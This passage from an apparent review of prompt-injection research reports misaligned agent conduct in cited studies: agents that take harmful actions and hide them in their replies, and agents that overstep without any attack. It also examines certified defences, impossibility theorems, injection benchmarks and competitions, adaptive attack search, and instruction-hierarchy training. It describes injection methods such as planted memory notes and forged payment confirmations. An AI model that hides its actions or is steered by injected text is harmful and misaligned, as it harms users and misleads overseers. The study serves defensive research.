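Nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a word, so the versions for text mask or replace words or characters instead. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens at random. Suppose the input has N tokens, the attacker has changed r of them, and each copy shows the model k tokens. The chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

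ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Such a copy is the same with or without the attack. The attacker can therefore take at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes from the winning answer and give the same share to the runner-up. The winner is safe if its lead is larger than 2(1 − ρ).

The theorem in the paper requires only a lead larger than 1 − 2ρ, a weaker condition that doesn't follow from the proof and fails in a simple case. Suppose a classifier answers correctly unless it sees one trigger word, and each copy keeps 70% of the tokens. A single planted trigger then appears in 70% of the copies and wins the vote, even though the answer is safe under the weaker condition. Under the correct condition, no answer can be certified when copies keep 70% of the tokens. The average radii of about 15 tokens that Cheng and colleagues report for this setting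 are therefore not valid guarantees.

Under the correct condition, if an injected paragraph makes up 100 of 1,000 tokens, even a unanimous vote is safe only when ρ is above one half, which limits each copy to six tokens. No assistant could process an invoice from six random tokens. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a model scored 34.2% on a four-option general knowledge exam when it saw a tenth of the tokens and 68.3% when it saw nine tenths. Guessing gives 25%.

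Certificates of this kind guarantee that an answer stays the same, even when it should change. If a certificate guarantees that no one-word change, including the removal of "not", can alter an assistant's decision, the assistant will treat "has confirmed" and "has not confirmed" alike. *CluCERT* (2025) states that masking words disrupts grammar and meaning, and describes the resulting certificates as ineffective against attacks that rephrase a text while keeping its meaning.

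SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that make a chatbot give harmful answers), replaces random characters instead. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. The rest is a calculation of how often random replacement changes that many characters, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* on two models with 7 billion parameters. Attack success rates fell gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero. For one type of attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve levelled off at about 1.3% with scattered changes and 4.3% when a block of characters was replaced.

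Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that a damaged attack fails with a certain probability, which they estimate from known attacks. This is more realistic, but the certificate covers only attacks that are as fragile as the tested ones. Many automatically generated jailbreaks end in near-nonsense strings that can stop working when a few characters change. A fluent email is much less fragile, and most readers would still understand "the user has conf!rmed the paymemt". If every damaged copy of an injection still worked, the guaranteed chance of blocking it would be zero.

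A certificate can cover fluent text if it measures an attack by the number of documents planted. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) studies agents that store notes from earlier sessions, where an attacker may have planted some of the notes. The agent retrieves 20 notes and answers the question five times, using five randomly chosen notes each time. A second model judges each answer, and the majority verdict decides. One planted note appears in a given run with probability 5/20, and in at least three of the five runs with probability 0.104. The attack can therefore succeed at most 10.4% of the time, whatever the note contains. In 450 trials with one planted note, it succeeded 8.0% of the time.

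This guarantee weakens as the attacker plants more notes. The limit rises to 40.2% with two and 68.4% with three. The guarantee also needs the other notes to supply the right answer, which suits questions about company policy better than the invoice assistant. A genuine confirmation is usually a single email too, so it would reach a majority of the runs only 10.4% of the time, and the assistant would ignore about nine out of ten. If the user asked the assistant to act on one particular email, there would be nothing else to outvote an injection in that email.

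Filtering out suspicious notes beforehand doesn't fix this. Sharma wrote false company policies in ordinary business language and tested them against a filter that checked for suspicious keywords, unusual text statistics and off-topic content. The attack succeeded in all 15 scenarios.

### Can a rewriter make every prompt safe?

These methods fail to provide a guarantee, but that doesn't prove that one is impossible. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove an impossibility result for programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let X be the space of prompts, and let f(x) score how harmful the model's response to prompt x is. A prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The rewriter D turns x into D(x), and one would like it to be:

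- *continuous*, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- *utility-preserving*, so that D(x) = x for every safe prompt;
- *complete*, so that f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

By the theorem, no rewriter can have all three properties if X is connected (roughly, all in one piece), f is continuous, and some prompts score below τ and others above it.

A one-dimensional example shows the main idea of the proof. Let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let f(x) = x, and let τ = 0.5. The rewriter has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 alone, since they are all safe. By continuity it must also leave 0.5 alone. But the score at 0.5 equals the threshold, so the rewriter isn't complete. In the general proof, connectedness ensures that the safe region has a boundary point like 0.5.

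The guaranteed failure is very mild, since it may be a single prompt that scores exactly τ. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that it is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless. They show that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if G > ℓ(K + 1) also holds. G is how steeply the score rises at the edge, K limits how far the rewriter can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ limits how fast the score changes along the rewriter's moves.

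The proof is computer-checked, so the only doubt is whether its assumptions describe real prompts. The least plausible assumption is that the space of prompts is connected, because prompts are strings of characters and no string lies between "pay" and "pat". In a space of separate points, every function is continuous, and the theorem doesn't apply. A rewriter that leaves safe prompts alone and replaces every unsafe one with "Summarise this email" then has all three properties, provided that this prompt is itself safe. The theorem doesn't rule out such a rewriter, but building it would require knowing which prompts are unsafe, which is hard. Bhatt and colleagues give a two-point version of this counterexample themselves.

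They offer two replies. The first is that any finite set of scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem does apply. But the prompt at the threshold may then lie between real prompts, where nobody can type it. The second is a separate theorem for finite sets, which shows that a complete, utility-preserving rewriter D must turn two different prompts into the same one. If u is unsafe, D(u) must be safe, so D leaves D(u) unchanged, and both u and D(u) end up as D(u). This is what replacing an attack with a harmless prompt involves. The one real drawback is that the model can no longer tell that there was an attack, so any detection has to happen earlier.

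Their experiment also shows why the theorem's continuity assumption matters. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses and placed 82 kinds of prompt on a grid, according to how indirect the request was and how strongly it appealed to authority. Of these, 66 were unsafe. They then calculated how many would stay unsafe if a rewriter could move each prompt a limited number of steps towards safety. The number was 55 with one step, 3 with five steps and none with eight. These rewriters jump from point to point on the grid instead of moving continuously, so the theorem does not rule out their success.

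Only one continuous rewriter in the experiment changed any prompts, and it moved them almost exactly along lines of equal harm, which made them hardly any safer. It left 68 kinds of prompt unsafe, 3 of which the theorem had predicted. The result agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence of how a serious defence would perform.

Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists, output filters, human review, or classifiers that reject a prompt outright. These are most of the defences a developer would consider.

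If an email forging the user's confirmation is word for word the same as a genuine one, any rewriter that looks only at the text must treat the two alike, whether or not it is continuous. The score f(x) can't be defined properly here, because the harm depends on whether the user has confirmed, which can't be determined from the text. The argument fails once the defence has information from outside the email, such as a confirmation in the chat window.

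### Can a model always tell whose text it is reading?

The other impossibility result concerns the model itself. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a language model turns trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal vectors. Suppose an ideal observer sees one such vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

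½(1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the vectors from trusted text and those from untrusted text. If TV is 0, the observer is guessing and is wrong half the time. If TV is 0.9, the error is 5%. Only a distance of exactly 1, with no overlap at all, allows perfect identification.

The formula is a standard result in statistics, so the question is whether the vectors overlap. The vectors that enter the model do, because a word such as "the" has the same vector whatever its source. But the model then combines each word with its context, including any tags around it, and its actions depend on these later vectors. Pant and colleagues assume that the later vectors also overlap, but do not prove it. They point out that an attacker can write the tags too. The surrounding software could remove forged tags, though, and the model's input would then contain enough information to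 identify every source correctly. Experiments are needed to test whether a model preserves that information.

Their own measurements don't settle it. They compared the vectors for system prompts and users' chat messages in Llama 3.1 8B, using maximum mean discrepancy instead of total variation. Two groups of vectors can lie close together without overlapping, which gives a small discrepancy but a total variation distance of 1. The two groups of text also differed in content and style, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of their source. Ye and colleagues' role-confusion experiments are better evidence because they kept the words identical, but they didn't show that every model must confuse its sources.

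The main theorem is about semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if decisions such as whether to allow a tool call depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and not on its encoding. For example, rewriting a request in an unusual alphabet should not change the decision. Pant and colleagues argue that a text can have infinitely many encodings but training covers only finitely many, so training can't guarantee the right behaviour on the rest.

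That much is correct, but the last step of the proof infers that the model lacks the property because training doesn't guarantee it. A program can be correct on inputs that nobody has tested. A model that never allows a tool call has the property, however much its internal vectors overlap. That model can't pay invoices, but it shows that overlap and finite training don't by themselves imply failure. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that good behaviour on a finite set of examples doesn't prove good behaviour on all inputs.

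In a small test, Pant and colleagues tried five known injection techniques on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both models refused the harmful request every time, although the injected text changed the length and wording of their answers.

Semantic-faithful control would not protect the invoice assistant anyway, because the false confirmation and a plainly worded order to send £400 to a stranger both work through their meaning. A model could act on both, whatever alphabet they were written in, and still satisfy the definition.

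Pant and colleagues exclude models that process trusted and untrusted text along separate paths, and systems in which a program outside the model authorises each tool call. In those systems, the model may still mistake an email for a message from its user, but that mistake alone no longer determines whether a payment goes through.

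## What do injection benchmarks measure, and what have they found?

No theorem puts a useful limit on the expected cost of a malicious email to the invoice assistant, so the developer has to estimate it by attacking the assistant and counting failures. Since 2024, researchers have built benchmarks for this, and AI companies have sponsored public competitions with prizes for breaking agents. The results are percentages that resemble the expected costs in the theory. How closely they match depends on how each test scores a run and who chooses the attacks.

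### How AgentDojo scores a run

Much of the later work builds on a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, designed around four simulated settings: an office suite, a workplace chat, a travel agency and a bank. The bank is close to the invoice assistant. A typical test there runs like this:

1. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file.
2. The benchmark puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as inside that file.
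3. The agent calls tools, which change the bank's simulated records.
4. One program inspects the records to see whether the agent paid the bill. Another checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance whether money went to the attacker's account.

Debenedetti and colleagues used programs as judges because text that hijacks an agent might also hijack a language model that was scoring it.

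Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The banking setting has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs, and the four settings together have 629. The benchmark has since grown, and Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) count over 900 pairs in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*.

The 2024 results are mainly of historical interest. Without an attack, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks, and attacks against the best-performing agents succeeded less than 25% of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

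### What the scores estimate

AgentDojo reports three measures, each with a rough counterpart in the theory of constrained agents. The mapping in this table is an inference, since Debenedetti and colleagues do not use that theory.

| Measure | Counterpart | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility: share of user tasks solved without an attack | V_r(π), expected reward | One reward for the whole run, with no discounting |
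| Utility under attack: share of pairs in which the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects | V_r(π∘ν), expected reward under attack | Side effects count as lost reward |
| Targeted attack success rate: share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met | V_c(π∘ν), expected cost under attack | The attacker's goal defines the cost, not the developer's rule |

An attack's effectiveness, the rise in expected cost, is then the attack success rate minus the rate at which the agent takes the same action without an injection. Its stealthiness, the change in expected reward, is utility under attack minus benign utility.

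AgentDojo's utility score can misrepresent stealthiness because it excludes runs in which the attack has side effects. Suppose an agent pays the user's bill in 80 out of 100 runs, with or without an attack, and under attack it also pays a thief in 30 of those 80. The bill is paid as often as before, so stealthiness as the theory defines it is zero. But AgentDojo's utility falls from 80% to 50%, which makes the attack look easy to notice.

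Defining failure by the attacker's goal catches thefts that the invoice assistant's £500 rule misses. A £400 payment to a thief counts as a full failure, even though it doesn't break the rule. But if an injection confuses the agent into paying the wrong supplier, the attack success rate stays at zero because the attacker wanted something else.

None of the three measures accounts for how often an agent would take the harmful action without an attack. This hardly matters when the action is a transfer to a stranger's account, which an agent is unlikely to make unprompted, but it matters more when agents overstep even without an attack, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the email experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. The attack success rate there was 54%, but the false claim raised the rate of overstepping by only about four percentage points.

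### Averages and worst cases

The theory's guarantees concern the worst possible adversary, while a benchmark tries particular attacks. Suppose a developer tries three attacks on ten test cases:

| Attack | Cases in which it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 10% |
| Average of the three | | 23% |
| Best attack for each case | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 60% |

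The adversary in an SA-MDP knows the true state and can choose a different false observation for each state, so 60% is the closest figure to the harm it can cause. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count this way when they test several attacks. The 60% is a lower bound on the worst case, because a fourth attack might work on the remaining cases.

According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the developer's tests of the model, reported that all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. If the attempts were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that attempts of this kind succeed less than 1.5% of the time.

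That limit does not cover other attacks or settings. When the same attack reached the model through a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would have been enough to reach that level, and 200 would have made success almost certain. The attack probably succeeded quickly against some targets and failed every time against others.

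### A competition to make agents break their rules

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming competition, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 60,000 attempts made an agent violate its deployment rules. In one scenario, a shopping agent knows that its user is 14 years old, and the attacker has to make it buy a gun. The competition counts breaches of rules that the developer set in advance, which is closer to the cost function in a CMDP than AgentDojo's attacker-defined goals are.

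Participants got every model to misbehave in every type of scenario they tested it on. On average, they succeeded in 12.7% of sessions with a model, and a session could include several attempts.

Much of this competition tested direct attacks, in which the attacker is the person chatting with the agent. These succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect attacks, which arrive through untrusted content, succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, at 4.2% against 36.8%. Participants chose what to try, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the headline total is a poor measure of the risk from email.

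Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so the results apply to an attacker who has a collection of proven attacks.

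### A competition to hide the damage

Gray Swan, the company that ran the first competition, then ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which was devoted to indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

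The attacker controlled a fixed part of one document, email or web page, much like the single component f in Kariyappa and colleagues' notation. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause.

In 34 of the 41 scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's final reply, and the attack failed if the reply revealed the attack, even if the agent had taken the action. For example, a user asks for any urgent emails, and the attacker has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

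Concealment differs from stealthiness. The user in this example sees a normal-looking summary, but the agent has failed at the task, so its true reward has fallen. Liu, Guo and colleagues assumed that an operator would notice a fall in reward. But the operator of a language model agent may learn how well the task went only from the agent's own report.

The success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They are this low partly because an attack counted as a success only if the agent's reply also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those passed the check on the reply. For Opus 4.5, under a quarter passed, so it took the harmful action about four times as often as its success rate suggests. A payment to a thief costs the same whether or not the agent mentions it, so the rate of harmful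 actions is the better estimate of cost.

The 0.5% success rate is also an average over 12,000 attempts, many of them by people who had not yet found an attack that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Participants had found successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Someone who already has one of these attacks can expect a success rate around a hundred times the published average.

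Dziemian and colleagues call their rates "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability", since real attackers usually know less about the conversation. The rates are not an upper bound in the theory's sense, because a more skilled attacker could do better than the average participant. Successes also kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

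More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but with so few models the correlation could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). The developer mattered more. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which scored similarly on a hard science test, had attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively.

Gray Swan has continued to run the arena with newer models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it held five more rounds between early 2026 and August.

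### How robust are the models of 2026?

Developers now publish injection results for many of their models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers Claude Opus 4.8, and Digital Applied (2026) compares that model with Claude Fable 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) give figures for OpenAI's models.

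| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, safeguards off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, safeguards on | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |

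The last figure is 100% minus the 97.13% robustness score. Each company chooses its own attacks and environments, so the table can't show whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-6 Sol.

Comparisons within one company's tests are more informative. VentureBeat reports that browser attacks with safeguards off and thinking on had success rates of 50.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Claude Mythos Preview. Newer models resist more attacks on their own, but safeguards made a much larger difference for Opus 4.8, cutting the rate by a factor of about 60. Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

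Direct attacks have almost stopped working against OpenAI's models, succeeding about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% against GPT-6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded far more often against both.

Dziemian and colleagues tested models on the same 2,679 arena attacks, each of which had succeeded against at least one competition model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, two of Google's older models, compared with 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

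Suppose the invoice assistant failed at the table's lowest nonzero rate for coding, 0.41% per malicious email, and each failure cost 1. Its expected cost after one such email would be 0.0041, within the threshold κ = 0.01. The third email would take the total to 0.0123, over the threshold. This assumes the thief's emails are no more effective than the test attacks. TechRepublic likewise notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a real breach.

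### Do attacks work better when they leave the user's task alone?

Liu, Guo and colleagues found that attackers can make a robot violate its safety limit while its reward stays the same or rises. If language model agents behave similarly, attacks that fit with what the user wanted should be among the strongest.

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. Its benchmark, StakeBench, simulates an online shop where the attacker can write only what a seller or reviewer could write. StakeBench records separately whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the user's task, which avoids AgentDojo's problem with side effects. A language model assigns these labels and agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time.

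Wang and colleagues tested two browsing agents, BrowserUse and NanoBrowser, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Indirect attacks succeeded in between 42% and 69% of runs. In one experiment, the user wanted to buy something and the researchers varied how far the attacker's goal was from that purchase:

| Attacker's goal | BrowserUse: success, task disrupted | NanoBrowser: success, task disrupted |
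|---|---|---|
| Buy a different product of the same kind | 70.8%, 12.5% | 79.2%, 8.3% |
| Buy a product of another kind | 30.6%, 9.7% | 27.8%, 12.5% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.6%, 27.8% | 27.8%, 48.6% |

The attacks closest to the user's request succeeded far more often than the others and rarely disrupted the task. In the first row, the attack succeeded without disrupting the task in at least 58% of BrowserUse's runs and 70% of NanoBrowser's, even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack. In these runs, a user who checked only that an order had gone through would not have noticed the attack.

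Across the whole benchmark, attacks meant to harm sellers, for instance by distorting their ratings, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs, compared with about 50% for attacks on the user. They also disrupted the user's task about twice as often, so an attack can succeed often without being stealthy.

The shopping experiment also doesn't test the reason Liu and colleagues gave. Their robots earned more reward by breaking a rule, whereas no rule was keeping the shopping agent from a higher reward. The agent was going to buy something anyway, and the attacker only had to change which product it chose. The practical prediction holds up fairly well here, but the theorem about tempting policies remains untested.

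### How much do fixed attacks miss?

A static attack can't do more harm than the worst attack, so in theory a static test can understate the worst case but not overstate it. Finding out how much it understates the harm requires experiments.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an adaptive attacker to AgentDojo and a related benchmark. A language model proposes an attack text for a given goal, the benchmark tries it on the defended agent, and the number of user tasks in which it worked guides the next proposal. After six rounds, the benchmark keeps the best new text. This table shows the effect on three filters, which are programs that remove suspicious content before the agent reads it. The agent used GPT-4o-mini.

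| Filter | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The static test gets the ranking wrong as well as the numbers. PIGuard looks the safest of the three in that test, but ProtectAI did best against the adaptive attacker. Both filters also removed useful text along with the injections, so even without an attack the agent completed a quarter to a half fewer tasks on every model.

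The difference was smaller on other models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter tested on that model would have appeared highly effective.

The adaptive attack did worse than the static one against some weak defences because Ma and colleagues required each new text to differ from the attacks that the search started with. A real attacker would keep the old attack if it worked better, so the larger of the two success rates is the better lower bound on how often a real attacker would succeed.

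Attack success also depended on how much the user's request left open. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by whether they specified the action and all its details, only the action, or neither. An instruction to do everything on an online to-do list specifies neither. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54.2% of such open-ended requests and on 17.3% of fully specified ones.

This fits the version of the theory in which the hidden state includes the user's wishes θ. When a user asks an agent to follow a to-do list, the list becomes real evidence about θ. An item added by an attacker then looks like any other item, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands has little to detect.

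*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, let a language model attack for up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see the defender's earlier responses, while the defender treated each round as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases in the first round and in 8.3% to 19.0% over all 15 rounds.

Part of that increase could come from having more tries rather than from adaptation. An attacker with an independent 1% chance in each round would succeed at least once in 15 rounds 14% of the time, without learning anything. Separating the two effects would require comparing the adaptive attacker with one that had 15 tries and no feedback. The distinction may not matter much to a defender, since an attacker who can send one email can usually send 15.

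The benchmark also found that the ranking of the models changed a lot from scenario to scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. A developer choosing a model to process invoices would learn more from tests on invoices than from either overall rate.

An agent's incompetence can also make attacks look weaker than they are. In a StakeBench experiment, an attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when BrowserUse had to navigate from the shop's front page to the product, and in 97.2% when the researchers started the agent at the injected text. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to runs in which the agent failed before it reached the attack. As agents become better at long tasks, more of them will reach it.

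### Can an attacker learn from successes alone?

AutoDojo's attacker has no access to the model's weights, doesn't know which defence is in place, and learns only how often each text succeeded. Ma and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because a thief can count the payments that arrive. The attacker in McMahan and colleagues' theorem about learning an attack by trial and error works under much the same conditions.

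After six rounds, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier adaptive attacks given the same number of trials on the target. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded 28.0% of the time and the best earlier attack 18.1%. Two of the four earlier attacks used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker.

AutoDojo finds good attacks quickly because its search starts from known attacks and uses a language model that already encodes a good deal of information about defences and plausible business prose. The theorem doesn't explain this speed, because a polynomial number of attempts is still too many when a short email can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. The search is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

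Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them against another. In the arena, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. But none of the sampled attacks that had succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against 9 models. Fan and colleagues found similar transfer with robots, using attacks developed on a substitute agent.

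Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them did alone. A developer who tests with only one automated attacker may therefore miss more than half of the attacks that three would find together.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests plant commands. AgentDojo writes each attacker's goal as an instruction to the agent, and the arena defines its attacks as malicious instructions. The false confirmation contains no instruction, so a good score on either benchmark is weak evidence that the invoice assistant would resist it. The refund and office cases from Zhang, Bertran and colleagues are an exception. In those cases, false facts got past a defence more often than commands did.

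StakeBench includes a small test in which the injected content is close to a false fact. Agents chose among three pack sizes of the same drink, and the researchers added false promotional cues to the picture of the least popular size. That size's share of selections rose from 10% to 77%. When the page also showed a low rating for it, the share was 23%. The rating helped because it gave the agent something to compare the picture with.

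In another StakeBench experiment, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by keeping a malicious review the same and changing the star rating beside it. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 55.6% of runs when the rating matched the review and in 19.4% when it contradicted it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contradiction made no difference. In practice the attacker writes both the review and the rating, so this check protects an agent only when the attacker can't control the second source.

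A proper test of the false confirmation would need pairs of cases, one in which the user has confirmed the payment and one in which an attacker falsely says so. An agent that never pays anyone would score well if the test counted only refusals, so the test would also have to check whether the agent makes the payments the user confirmed.

Benchmarks also leave rules about totals largely untested. Suppose the company limits payments to new suppliers to £1,000 a week. Three payments of £400 would break this rule, although each is acceptable by itself. AgentDojo checks whether the attacker's goal was met by the end of a single run, the arena gives the agent one turn, and the defenders in *Adaptive Adversaries* keep no memory between rounds. None of these designs tracks an agent's spending across separate tasks.

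Scoring each run as a success or a failure also hides how much damage an attack does. In the earlier example, a persistent email gave the assistant a 30% chance of making a forbidden payment on each of ten invoices. If the decisions are independent, 97% of runs would include at least one forbidden payment, and a benchmark would score each of those runs as a single failure. The assistant would make three forbidden payments per run on average, and a CMDP would count each one.

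The benchmarks differ most from the constrained theory on rules that get in the way of the task. In AgentDojo, sending money to a thief doesn't help pay the user's bill, so an agent can refuse without giving up any reward. In the gun-buying scenario, a rule blocks a purchase, but the purchase is the attacker's aim, not a legitimate task. The invoice assistant is different because waiting for confirmation delays legitimate payments.

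To test the result about tempting policies, a benchmark would need tasks that an agent completes more often when it breaks a rule. It would also need to report completion and violation rates separately, with and without the attack. If a false confirmation raised both rates, the agent would have failed like the robot car that drove faster and broke its speed limit.

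## Does training against attacks make a language model agent robust?

A developer can also train an agent against attacks, as Liu, Guo and colleagues did with their robots. The methods for language models differ from theirs mainly in the source of the attacks.

| Training method | Source of the attacks | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | A near-worst attacker, updated with the agent | Reward, minus an adjustable penalty for cost |
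| Instruction ranking | A fixed attacker model that revises each attack against the current agent | Obeying the higher-ranked instruction |
| SecAlign | Simple rules that insert a second instruction into a task's data | Preferring the answer to the user's instruction |
| Co-training | An attacker model that learns along with the agent | Completing the task without carrying out the attack |

### Ranking instructions by source

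Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a version from OpenAI. It ranks the system message, which comes from the model's provider, above the developer, the developer above the user, and the user above tool output. The model should work down this ranking. If Fᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses that are still acceptable and Cᵢ is the set that the next role's instructions allow, then

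Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ if they don't

In other words, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one.

The training tasks are simple enough for a program to grade. For example, a high-ranking message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN. One round of training runs like this:

1. An attacker model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the agent break the rule.
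2. The attacker tries the message on the current agent, sees the program's verdict and revises the message, within a fixed number of tries.
3. The agent answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that obeyed the rule.

The attacker model never changes, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on an improving agent.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections, its robustness rose from 44% to 100%. Its scores on science and mathematics exams hardly changed. In chat, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

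A model could also do well in this training by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, robustness was slightly higher, but the score for avoiding needless refusals dropped from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related requests dropped from 77.3% to 61.3%.

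The ranking formula, taken literally, stops neither attack on the invoice assistant. The false confirmation contains no instruction to rank. The order to send £400 to a stranger doesn't conflict with the £500 rule or with a request to pay this week's invoices, so the assistant could obey all three. The assistant also needs a rule against following instructions in emails. The result on the internal injections suggests that training can produce something close to this rule, at least for familiar commands.

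### Preferring the answer to the user's request

SecAlign builds on an earlier method, StruQ, which puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate message types and fine-tunes the model on correct answers. SecAlign adds wrong answers for comparison. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give an example in which the user wants a recipe for a dish, and the data contain the word "omelette" and a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer, y₊, is the recipe, and the rejected answer, y₋, is about yoga. Training minimises

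−log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)])

Here x is the input with the injection, π₀ is the model before training, β is a scaling factor, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the recipe and less likely to discuss yoga, compared with π₀.

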